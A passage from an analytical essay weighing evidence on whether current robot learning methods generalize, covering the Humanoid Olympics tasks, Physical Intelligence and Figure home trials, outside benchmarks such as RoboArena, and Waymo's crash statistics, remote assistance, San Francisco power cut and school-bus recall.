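Holson, who used to work at Google X and is now at OpenAI, published his list of 15 tasks in September 2025. He demonstrated them himself in a silver bodysuit. His point was that sprinting and dancing robots are less useful than ones that can do laundry and cook, and that the useful tasks are harder. Because he was not working for the companies that took part, they couldn't pick tasks that suited their robots. These were the tasks, with the ones that nobody had claimed by January 2026 marked:

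| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Round doorknob | Self-closing door that the robot pushes (unclaimed) | Self-closing door that the robot must hold open |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang an inside-out dress shirt (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog poop bag | Peel an orange (unclaimed without a tool) |
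| Wet work | Wipe a counter | Clean peanut butter off its own fingers | Wash a greasy pan |

Holson chose tasks for the list that he thought would be too hard for the standard combination of cameras, simple grippers and recorded demonstrations. He told Scientific American that he expected robots to complete some bronze tasks within a month or two, and the hardest tasks in a year or a year and a half.

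On 22 December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) presented ten of the tasks, including gold-medal tasks in three of the five events. The robot also peeled an orange, which some reports count as an eleventh task, but it broke the rules by using a metal tool. The robot could not attempt the dress shirt task because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. Another company, Sunday Robotics, did the rolled socks task.

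The company changed some of the conditions. It used fixed arms for several tasks that Holson had intended for mobile robots. In the key task, the robot picked up the key from the table, although a person was supposed to hand it over. Holson still lists a harder, one-handed version as unclaimed.

Physical Intelligence trained its model separately for each task, with under nine hours of data for most of them. The sock task was typical, with about eight hours. Even with this task-specific training, the robots were much slower than people and succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average. At that rate, a company needs about two takes to film a success. The robots got 72% of the way through a task on average, counting each success as 100%, so the failed attempts got only about 42% of the way on average.

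Physical Intelligence says it made no special effort to raise the success rate and that the work was not a focused research project. Its RECAP experiments with espresso and boxes suggest that practice would have helped.

### Evidence for both sides

Holson had wrongly expected his tasks to need force sensing. He had also thought that keys and socks would require hands with many fingers, and that cleaning would require a robot that could withstand getting wet. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote in an analysis quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. He now thinks home robots are at least six years away. Before the results, he would have said at least 15.

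An expert set tasks to find the limits of current methods, and robots completed most of them about a year sooner than he expected. A sceptic's list of things that robots can't do is therefore likely to go out of date quickly.

Another part of the experiment supports the optimists. Physical Intelligence repeated the fine-tuning with a standard vision-language model that had no earlier training on robots. This model never completed a task and got only 9% of the way through on average. The difference between 9% and 72% suggests that skills transferred from other tasks and helped the robots learn the new ones, though the robots still needed hours of demonstrations before they could use those skills.

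Sceptics can reply that premise 4 describes this case. The company knew the tasks, recorded people doing them, trained the robot on the recordings and then filmed it doing the same tasks. Holson himself warned that the robot might fail with a different table, lighting and sock. The results don't show how it would handle a household task that nobody had prepared it for.

He added that each step towards generalization seems to need about ten times as much data. If a task needs nine hours of data with one sock on one table, it would need 90 hours to work with other socks, and 900 hours to work in other homes as well. A thousand household tasks would then need 900,000 hours, or about 450 people operating robots full time for a year. A large company could pay for that, so the estimate doesn't support the claim that current methods will never work. The true figure could be much lower if related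 tasks share data, or much higher if customers want a robot that succeeds more than half the time.

Another objection to training for one task at a time is economic. Understanding AI argues that conventional machines already do most tasks valuable enough to justify so much effort. Robots that learn would be worth their cost on the many small jobs that don't merit hundreds of demonstrations each.

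### The harder list

In January 2026 Holson published 15 new tasks:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg sunny-side up and plate it | Separate the yolk using the shell |
| Tools | Clean up ketchup | Hammer a nail flush with the wood | Wind and throw a yo-yo |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback it is holding | Sort a poker hand |
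| Whole body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the trash | Get into a car and buckle up |

Many of these tasks lack something that made earlier ones easier. A robot can't slow down to catch an egg, drive in a nail or throw a yo-yo, and it can't repair a broken yolk. To take out the trash, it has to deal with a bag, a door, some steps and a gate in sequence. The coffee table task adds a person whose movements the robot has to follow. Holson describes today's robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". He wants an uncut video and allows a robot ten times as long as a person would take, which is 46 minutes for the duvet cover.

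More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the 15. Companies had claimed 12 of the September tasks in about four months, so the new list seems much harder. But the difference may partly reflect what companies chose to work on, since nobody has to enter or report a failed attempt.

One of Holson's tasks had a rough public test in August 2026 at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. More than 2,000 robots took part in 50 events, half of which were copied from human sports, according to Jonathan Roberts of Queensland University of Technology. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that robots broke records in the sprints but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails.

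In Figure's bedroom video from May 2026, two robots spread and smooth a comforter on a bed. This is close to one of the new tasks, but Holson's version also requires top and bottom sheets and decorative pillows. Figure does not report a success rate or the number of takes.

In April a Chinese company, Xingdong Era, claimed to have beaten Physical Intelligence at three of the tasks on the September list, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that the robot peeled an orange without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds, used a key in 49 seconds and turned a sock inside out after 120 training examples, about a third fewer than Physical Intelligence used. If Holson accepts the orange result, Xingdong Era has won that gold medal. But the figures come from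 the company and include no success rates, so they show that the robot was faster on a good run, but not how often it succeeds.

### What one success can establish

As with the folding videos, a demonstration proves that a robot can do something, but reliability and transfer need other evidence. One success can still be a strong result, because it is enough to refute a claim that robots can't do a task without some missing ingredient. The peanut butter sandwich demonstration refuted Holson's belief about force sensing in this way.

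The same rule applies to failures. The video of Optimus falling in Miami shows that an Optimus can fall, but not how often it does. Sceptics who share such clips are generalizing from one event, as optimists do when they share a video of a perfect dishwasher run.

Brooks blames much of the confusion on how people judge robots. He told Scientific American that a robot's performance on one thing "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human".

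By this standard, premise 4 is correct about the Humanoid Olympics results, because Physical Intelligence published how it trained its robots. The premise remains unproved for most other famous videos, because outsiders don't know what the robots had practised. Those videos therefore provide little evidence either way about whether the robots could cope with an unfamiliar home.

Developing a dependable product can also take far longer than the first success suggests. Rivière and Denain warn that a robot that seems to have solved a task in a demonstration may prove unreliable in deployment. Holson gives the example of Waymo, whose cars were driving on roads in 2009, though he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

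## Trials in homes and with objects the robots had not seen

Some developers have tested their robots in homes they had kept out of the training data. These trials are the most direct evidence on premise 2, that present systems are reliable only near their training data, because the experimenters decided beforehand what would be new. "Unseen" can refer to the place, the objects, the task, or the pairing of a task with a particular robot, and each trial changed only some of these.

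### A hundred training homes

Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in April 2025. The announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), argues that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting, rather than agility or dexterity. The technical paper, Black, Brown and colleagues' *π0.5*, describes robots with two arms, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. The training data included about 400 hours of these robots doing chores in about 100 homes. Those recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, many of them fixed to a table, and from images and text on the web.

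The company then tested the model in three real homes. The training data covered the robots and the kinds of chore, but not these homes or the furniture and objects in them. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task in each home. A person gave one general command, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and the model broke it into steps. Most of the tasks had several stages and took two to five minutes. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that moved half the dishes got about 50%. Black and colleagues report consistent success on a variety of tasks in every home.

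In a second experiment, Black and colleagues measured how much the number of training homes affects performance. They trained versions of the model on mobile-robot recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version received the same number of distinct examples, so any improvement had to come from variety, not quantity. They tested these versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms, where scores had been similar to those in real homes. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations.

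The 104-location version did about as well as a version trained on recordings from the test rooms themselves, so for these chores, unfamiliar rooms reduced the robot's performance very little. This is a real problem for premise 2 if "near the training data" means "in the same room".

The result depended on the rest of the training mix. When Black and colleagues left out the other sources and trained only on mobile-robot recordings, both the 104-location version and the version trained in the test rooms did much worse. They say it is infeasible to collect enough robot data to cover every plausible situation in long chores such as cleaning a kitchen, which is close to what sceptics claim in premise 3. Their solution is to also train on data from other robots and from the web.

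A robot can score the same in familiar and unfamiliar rooms and still be unreliable, for example if it drops one plate in five in both. Unfamiliar objects were also harder for the robot than familiar ones. When it had to pick a named object from a kitchen counter, adding more homes to the training data improved its performance faster for familiar categories of object than for unfamiliar ones. Web data made no clear difference to the complete chores but was important for the unfamiliar objects, as one would expect if a VLA gets its general knowledge mostly from the web.

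### New tasks, and old tasks on a different robot

A year later, π0.7 was tested on harder kinds of novelty. Ai and colleagues report that it often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60% to 80% of the time on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. Premise 2 predicts a drop, but this one is much smaller than the one on LIBERO-PRO, where some models' success rates fell from above 90% to zero.

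The high scores on familiar tasks are also partly a new achievement. The model had learned espresso making, box folding, laundry and several of Holson's challenges from its training data, and without fine-tuning it did them about as well as the company's earlier models, each fine-tuned for one task. Some of its skill came from those specialist models, because its training data included recordings of them at work. An owner can now use one model for many jobs, but engineers had to train the specialists first.

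Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 follows instructions in unfamiliar rooms, using 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each in four kitchens and two bedrooms. The rooms were messy enough that the robot could have done many other things, so a policy that relied on the scene instead of the instructions would fail. π0.7 followed considerably more of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6. On a cluttered desk, all three models could follow requests like "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 was much better at requests like "pick up the fruit on the largest plate".

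The company had recorded most of its folding data on small, light, two-armed robots. It then tested whether π0.7 could fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, heavier and harder to control precisely. The training data included these arms doing other tasks, but never folding laundry. The robot completed 80% of its attempts and got 85.6% of the way through the task on average.

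The ten human operators who attempted the same job succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task on average. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience, which put them in the company's top 2%. The comparison is fair to the model, since it and the operators all knew the task but had not practised it on these arms. It is a poor guide to how well people fold shirts in general, because an adult folding the same shirts by hand would presumably almost never fail.

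The robot's movements are evidence that imitation learning produced something more flexible than replay of a stored path. On the small robots, operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 lowered the gripper vertically, which suits those arms better. The method also differed when π0.7 had to put a shirt in a bag. The small robot needs one arm to hold the bag open and another to insert the shirt, while the taller UR5e used a single arm. However, the model may have drawn these grasps from other tasks recorded on the same arms.

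The best-known test of π0.7 was cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. Ai and colleagues write that simply asking the robot to do an unfamiliar task this long, which can take up to five minutes, would not work, so a person coached it through steps such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The same method worked for emptying the air fryer and toasting a bagel. Earlier models did very poorly under coaching because they couldn't follow the individual instructions well enough.

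The coach planned the task and watched the robot's progress while the model produced the movements. The company then used the coach's instructions to train a second network that gives the same kind of instructions automatically. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this network as with the coach, without any new recordings of movement. Talking a robot through a job a few times would be far less work for an owner than recording hundreds of demonstrations.

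Coaching also resembles the labelling step in Bendale and Boult's definition of open-world recognition. But the experimenters stepped in because they knew the task was too difficult, not because the robot had noticed that it needed help.

π0.7 needed no coaching for shorter tasks. It pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped a pair of headphones and spun a desk fan, although the company had collected no robot data for these tasks. The researchers also kept recordings from earlier generalization tests out of the training data, which removes one obvious way for test data to leak into training. But similar kitchen appliances did appear in videos of people and outside datasets.

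### Thirty rented homes

Figure ran the largest of these trials. On 17 September 2026 its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test a humanoid controlled by a new model, Helix 2.5. The robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026). Figure also says that the robot, which averaged 14 trials per home, succeeded at least once in every home.

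There were three tasks, and Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules, which Figure fixed before the trials:

| Task | What the robot had to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | Put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | One minute per toy |
| Fold towels | Fold every towel so that its four corners nearly meet, within an inch | Three minutes per towel |
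| Make a bed | Bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

The robot got no credit for partly completing a task, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. For each task, Figure used one fixed version of the model in all 30 homes and did not use the test results to choose which version to report. The grading was blind, which normally means that the people judging a run don't know which model controlled the robot. This is useful for judgments such as whether a duvet is smooth, because a judge who wants the new model to win may be generous.

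These rules require the robot to complete the whole task but give it plenty of time. A person could probably pick up 15 toys in a minute or two, while the robot had up to 15 minutes. In one of Figure's videos, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). In another, it missed an object on the first try, changed its angle and tried again. Figure also reports that the robot sometimes stepped back or walked round the bed to correct a mistake. Such recoveries are the main way to keep errors from compounding, and the long time limits allowed for them.

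Figure released about four hours of footage, far more than companies usually show. But 420 trials in four hours would average only 34 seconds each, so the footage can't show all of them at normal speed, and the published count is better evidence than the video.

The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained it to tidy, fold and make beds in other places, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* makes clear. Reports that the robot had never been trained for the tests are therefore misleading. "Zero-shot" here means that the place and the objects were new. The experiment doesn't test whether the robot could do a household task it hadn't been trained on, such as setting the table.

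Figure set aside the test objects before the experiments began. An AI model, with people checking its work, then confirmed that none of these objects appeared in the training data for the three tasks. The check did not cover Index, the much larger collection of human video on which Figure had pretrained the robots' model. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that people in more than 100 countries had uploaded over 16 million videos through the company's app.

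Figure points out that none of the three tasks accounts for more than 1.90% of Index, so the dataset was not built around the test. It could still contain a great deal of relevant video. In August, people were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,200 hours a day, and 1.90% of one day's uploads would be around 820 hours before filtering. The model may therefore have learned from videos of a very large number of people folding towels, though not from robots doing so in the test homes.

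**Contribution of the human video.** Figure trained a second policy with the same design, training settings and robot data for the three tasks, but without Index. It succeeded in 9% of trials in the rented homes. (Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* gives the more exact figure of 8.3%.) Since pretraining was the only difference, it must account for the first policy's higher success rate of 56%.

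This is the best evidence so far that robots can learn from human video. It weakens premise 3, because people can record themselves far more cheaply than they can operate robots. Both sides can cite the two numbers. The narrowly trained policy failed almost everywhere outside its training homes, as premise 2 predicts, but broader training fixed much of the problem.

However, the 9% policy was a weak baseline. It started from random weights and learned only from robot data for the three tasks, whereas most robot models, including Figure's previous one, Helix 02, start from a vision-language model. The experiment shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than the usual pretraining. The tasks also require little delicacy, so they don't test Brooks's argument that video leaves out touch.

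Figure also tested the effect of more video by training four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the last using eight times as much as the first. It measured how well each model predicted the robot's next movements on data it hadn't seen. The error fell steadily each time the amount of data doubled. Before training the last model, Figure predicted its error from the results of the other three, and the prediction was off by 0.54% of the total change in error.

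Such a regular trend makes spending more on data easier to justify, and ifanr reports that Figure plans to collect 100 times as much. But Figure measured the trend over an eightfold increase, or three doublings. A hundredfold increase is more than six and a half doublings, so the plan relies on the trend continuing well beyond the measured range. The trend also concerns errors in predicted movements, and a policy can predict most movements slightly better and still fail at the same chore. No published curve yet relates this error to the share of chores completed.

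**How to read 56%.** Suppose that tidying had the same success rate as the three tasks together, and that the robot's chance of success was the same for each of 14 toys and independent of the others. To finish 56% of the time, it would need to put away each toy with a probability of

0.56^(1/14) ≈ 0.96

This robot would score about 96% under π0.5's method, which gives credit for each completed step, but 56% for the same performance under Figure's whole-task rule. The two companies' scores therefore can't be compared directly, and Figure's lower score doesn't mean its robot is worse.

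An owner, though, cares about the whole task. An owner who asked for all three chores every day would find an average of 1.3 a day unfinished or badly done. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* judges the success rate too low for consistent housework, and Figure says that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

Unfamiliarity may not be the main reason for the failures. Figure compared Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes with a Helix 02 policy that had trained for the same task in the place where it was tested. Their success rates were similar, although Helix 2.5 had used half as much data for the task. If robots fail about as often in places where they have trained, part of the problem is a general lack of skill. The comparison involves two different models, so it can't separate the causes. Testing Helix 2.5 in a home where it had trained would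 do that, as Black and colleagues did for π0.5 with a version trained on data from the test rooms.

### A language model in charge of a humanoid

In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University and the California Institute of Technology connected GPT Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to a G1 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. They did not train a robot policy for the test. HomeBody uses a library of ready-made skills in place of a VLA's learned action generator. The skills include walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer. GPT Astra selects a skill, receives a signal showing whether it worked, and then selects the next step.

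Before receiving a task, the robot explores the kitchen. It records video, depth images and laser scans from viewpoints the model selects. The model uses these recordings to build a simulated copy of the room, so it can keep track of things the robot can't currently see.

Huh and colleagues show the robot doing two tasks in a kitchen it had not visited. In the first, it gathers bags of coffee on the kitchen island and throws away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In the second, a person says they have forgotten their medicine. The medicine is out of sight, so the robot uses its stored images to work out which drawer to open, brings the medicine to the person and then throws away a carton.

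This kitchen counted as unseen because nobody had trained a policy there, but the robot was allowed to look around first. That seems reasonable, since a new cleaner would do the same. The requests were open-ended, and the second required the robot to infer what the person wanted and where to find it. A language model trained on web text is well suited to such problems, and HomeBody is evidence that it can now solve some of them for a physical robot.

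HomeBody's physical abilities are much more restricted. If a job requires a movement that isn't in the library, such as wringing out a cloth, the model can interpret the request correctly but cannot carry it out. Engineers can add skills, but they have to build or train each one. The main limit is therefore the supply of dependable skills rather than the system's understanding of the kitchen. The two filmed tasks do not show how often the system fails. The skill videos suggest that it is slow, because the clip of the robot taking an object from a drawer plays at between 4 and 14 times normal speed.

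### Tests by outsiders

Companies choose which tasks to test and when their model is ready, while outsiders have less reason to choose tasks that suit the robot. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab were early testers of π0, Physical Intelligence's first model. *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, their account of the trials, begins by describing how roboticists would spend months on engineering and data collection, only to find that a small change in the surroundings broke the policy. Given that history, a model that did something sensible in a new laboratory would already be an advance.

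Wang, Leonard and colleagues say in *Evaluating pi0 in the Wild*, the poster on the same work, that they found it hard to test every feasible task rigorously. They borrowed the "vibe-checking" that people use with chatbots, trying whatever requests seemed interesting and watching what happened. This is a good way to discover strengths and failures, because nobody has to predict them in advance, but it gives a poor estimate of the success rate, since the result depends on what the testers happen to ask.

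*RoboArena* (2025), which grew out of that work, makes informal testing more systematic. Evaluators at seven universities ran more than 600 paired comparisons of seven general-purpose policies on real robots. In each, an evaluator chose any scene and task, ran two policies without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better and why. The organisers combined these judgments into a ranking.

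This design answers some of the objections to company trials. Different people keep inventing new requests, so developers have no list of tasks to train on beforehand, and the test comes closer to an open world. Evaluators don't know which model they are testing, so they can't favour one they like.

A ranking doesn't measure reliability, though. People often express such rankings as Elo ratings, which come from chess. On the usual Elo scale, if one policy's rating is d points above another's, the chance that it wins a comparison is

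1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so a policy with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the time. A policy that gets a cup halfway to the sink beats one that never touches the cup, so a policy could rank first without ever completing a task. RoboArena is therefore best for comparing how well methods generalize, and a robot's owner would still need to know how often the top policy succeeds.

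Nvidia publishes absolute scores on RoboLab, a more recent set of simulated tasks, and reports that policies rank there much as they do in RoboArena. On a June 2026 version of the leaderboard, π0 succeeded in 6.4%, 1.9% and 0.5% of trials in three groups of tasks. A variant called π0-FAST, which represents movements differently, scored 23.3%, 8.8% and 6.4%. Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6 scored 10.0%, 5.0% and 2.7%.

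These numbers are surprisingly low for models whose makers have shown them doing skilled work. But the three models ranked only 18th to 20th, so their results don't represent the state of the art. The list shows how much worse a well-known model can do when someone other than its maker chooses the tasks, and how quickly newer models have overtaken it.

Toyota Research Institute, which develops its own robot models, tested them unusually carefully in its 2025 study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The study compared policies pretrained on many tasks, which the institute calls "large behavior models", with policies trained on a single task. The institute ran blind, randomised trials on real robots and in simulation. Pretraining on many tasks made the policies more successful and more robust, and let them learn complex new tasks from a fraction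 of the data. This agrees with Physical Intelligence's and Figure's finding that broad experience helps, but the policies still needed later training, and the benefit was largely that this training needed less data.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes that later training at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. The company adapted π0.5 to a single job, which was to take a transparent bag of accessories from a cluttered pile and fit it into the space left in a cardboard package, low enough for the package to close. The engineers repeatedly fine-tuned and tested the model on the factory floor. π0.5 could already tidy unfamiliar bedrooms, but it needed considerable work before it could pack one kind of bag, because the factory needed reliability and the bag was transparent, loose and awkward to insert.

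### Why company and outside results differ

Much of the variation in the reported results comes from differences in what each test changed. Physical Intelligence reports 60% to 80% on unseen tasks, and Figure reports 56% in unseen homes. On Nvidia's leaderboard, π0 scores less than 10% in every group.

| Test | New | Familiar | Who chose the tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 in homes | Place, objects | Kinds of chore, robot | The developer | About as good as a version trained in the test rooms |
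| π0.7, shirt folding | Pairing of task and robot | Folding, on other robots | The developer | 80% success |
| π0.7, air fryer | Place, long task | Individual skills, similar appliances | The developer | Worked with coaching |
| Helix 2.5 | Place, objects | All three tasks, robot | The developer | 56% success |
| HomeBody | Place, requests | Library of skills | The developers | Two filmed tasks |
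| RoboArena | Whatever the evaluator chose | Type of robot | Outside evaluators | A ranking |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of task. Figure tested three chores it had trained the robot to do, while RoboArena's evaluators could ask for anything and the policies received no preparation for the specific request. Doing a familiar task in a new home mostly changes how the scene looks. Gao and colleagues found that policies handle such changes more easily than new movements, which an outsider's task often requires.

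Outside evaluations also often cover older models, because outsiders usually have to test what companies have released. π0, for example, is three versions older than π0.7. Scores on LIBERO-Plus rose so quickly that an outside evaluation can be out of date by the time other people read it. π0's scores also don't show how Helix 2.5 would do with a task chosen by an outsider.

Companies also test on robots whose cameras, arms and grippers match those in their training data. A university may mount its cameras somewhere else, and camera position was still a weakness for a leading model on LIBERO-Plus in 2026. A customer who buys a complete robot wouldn't have this problem, because the manufacturer would put the cameras in the same place on every unit. Outside tests with a different camera setup may therefore underestimate how well household products work, but they are probably more realistic than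 the company's own results for a factory that wants to run a downloaded model on its existing arms.

Narrow fine-tuning makes the gap look even larger on tests like LIBERO-PRO. π0.7 learned from many more scenes and followed instructions that contradicted its training data, so a company can reduce this weakness by training more broadly.

But even when robots have been trained broadly, their developers still have an advantage if they choose the test. Ai and colleagues knew which long tasks needed a coach, and Figure knew which chores its robot had learned. An owner would make requests without knowing such limits, and the robots in these trials had no proven way to signal that they couldn't do what was asked.

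## Robots and driverless cars already working among the public

Commercial use is a harder test for robots than a planned trial, because the robots must cope for months with unplanned situations caused by customers, passers-by and the weather. It is easier in one respect, since the company chooses the place and the job. So far, machines that move around have passed this test much more often than machines that handle objects.

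### Which tasks have left the laboratory

In their February 2026 survey, Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks, judging each by the best robot available, whether that was a humanoid, an arm, a drone or a submarine. They used five levels:

| Level | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have some of the skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
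| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven value | Picking varied warehouse items, inspecting things underwater |

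All three navigation tasks had reached real use, and none of the six household tasks had. The ratings are ten months old, but later news doesn't clearly change them. For example, Figure's robots have since sorted packages for 200 hours, but they did it at Figure's own headquarters.

Rivière and Denain argue that autonomy works where the surroundings are controlled or where errors do little harm. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course, but an error that size would stop it from picking up a glass. Warehouse picking also requires precision, but the owner can design the building around the robot. Housework is harder because it requires precision in a place that keeps changing.

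City traffic doesn't fit this explanation well. No company controls a street, and a small steering error at speed can kill someone. Rivière and Denain mention driverless taxis as a success without rating them. The taxis are the longest real-world test of whether a machine can cope with the long tail of rare situations.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo, a sister company of Google, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction is

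1 − 0.67 / 3.77 ≈ 82%

Waymo's cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected with human drivers. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The difference was largest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles instead of an expected 404. It was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 instead of 169, which include cases where someone else drives into the back of a Waymo.

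Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. They count crashed vehicles, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice, which is correct because the mileage total includes both cars. They also raise the injury rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

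That last step favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and the reduction would still be 74%. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and the human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with an ageing human-driven fleet mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Braking alone seems unlikely to explain a 96% reduction at intersections, though a comparison with the newest human-driven cars would be fairer.

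An outside study supports Waymo's claim that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

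These figures measure common dangers well, but not very rare ones. If an event happens on average once every 500 million miles, there is a 58% chance that it hasn't happened in 271 million miles. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so the same event would happen about 6,000 times a year if driverless cars replaced every human driver.

### What the remote staff do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car sends remote staff a question when its software is uncertain, and that the software can use or reject the answer. The staff don't watch the cars continuously or drive them. Only a US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can remotely move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

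In February 2026, about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people working around the clock can provide at most about 706,000 minutes of attention a week, or less than two minutes per ride, so they can't be secretly driving the cars. But a yes-or-no answer may take only a few seconds, so they could still answer several questions on every ride.

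The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked Waymo, Tesla and five other companies how often remote staff help their cars, and reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven refused to answer. Tesla did disclose that its remote staff can drive a car at up to ten miles per hour. Frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, as Markey's office argues, but it wouldn't affect the crash figures, which describe the cars and their remote staff together.

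### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply.

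This worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that requests rose far above normal at around 5 p.m. and that agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to fetch or move the car in the remaining cases.

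Dark traffic lights were familiar individually, but having so many cars need help at once was not. A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can overwhelm a system. Suppose 70 agents can each answer one request a minute. If each of 3,000 cars asks for help once every two hours, 25 requests arrive per minute and none has to wait. If 829 of those cars start asking every ten minutes while the rest continue as before, about 101 requests arrive per minute. The queue then grows by 31 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait more than four minutes.

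Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

Waymo says it has since set up an alert for sudden rises in such requests. Its staff can also mark a whole district as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. These changes deal with power cuts, but an earthquake would cause other damage as well as dark traffic lights. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The cars might also be unable to get help then, since the December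 power cut disrupted mobile networks too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that in a disaster, hundreds of frozen cars could get in the way of emergency vehicles.

### The school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. In the autumn of 2025, bus cameras in Austin repeatedly recorded Waymo cars failing to stop. Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November, but the school district reported at least three more cases afterwards, according to The Washington Times (2025). In December the company formally recalled the software of 3,067 cars. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

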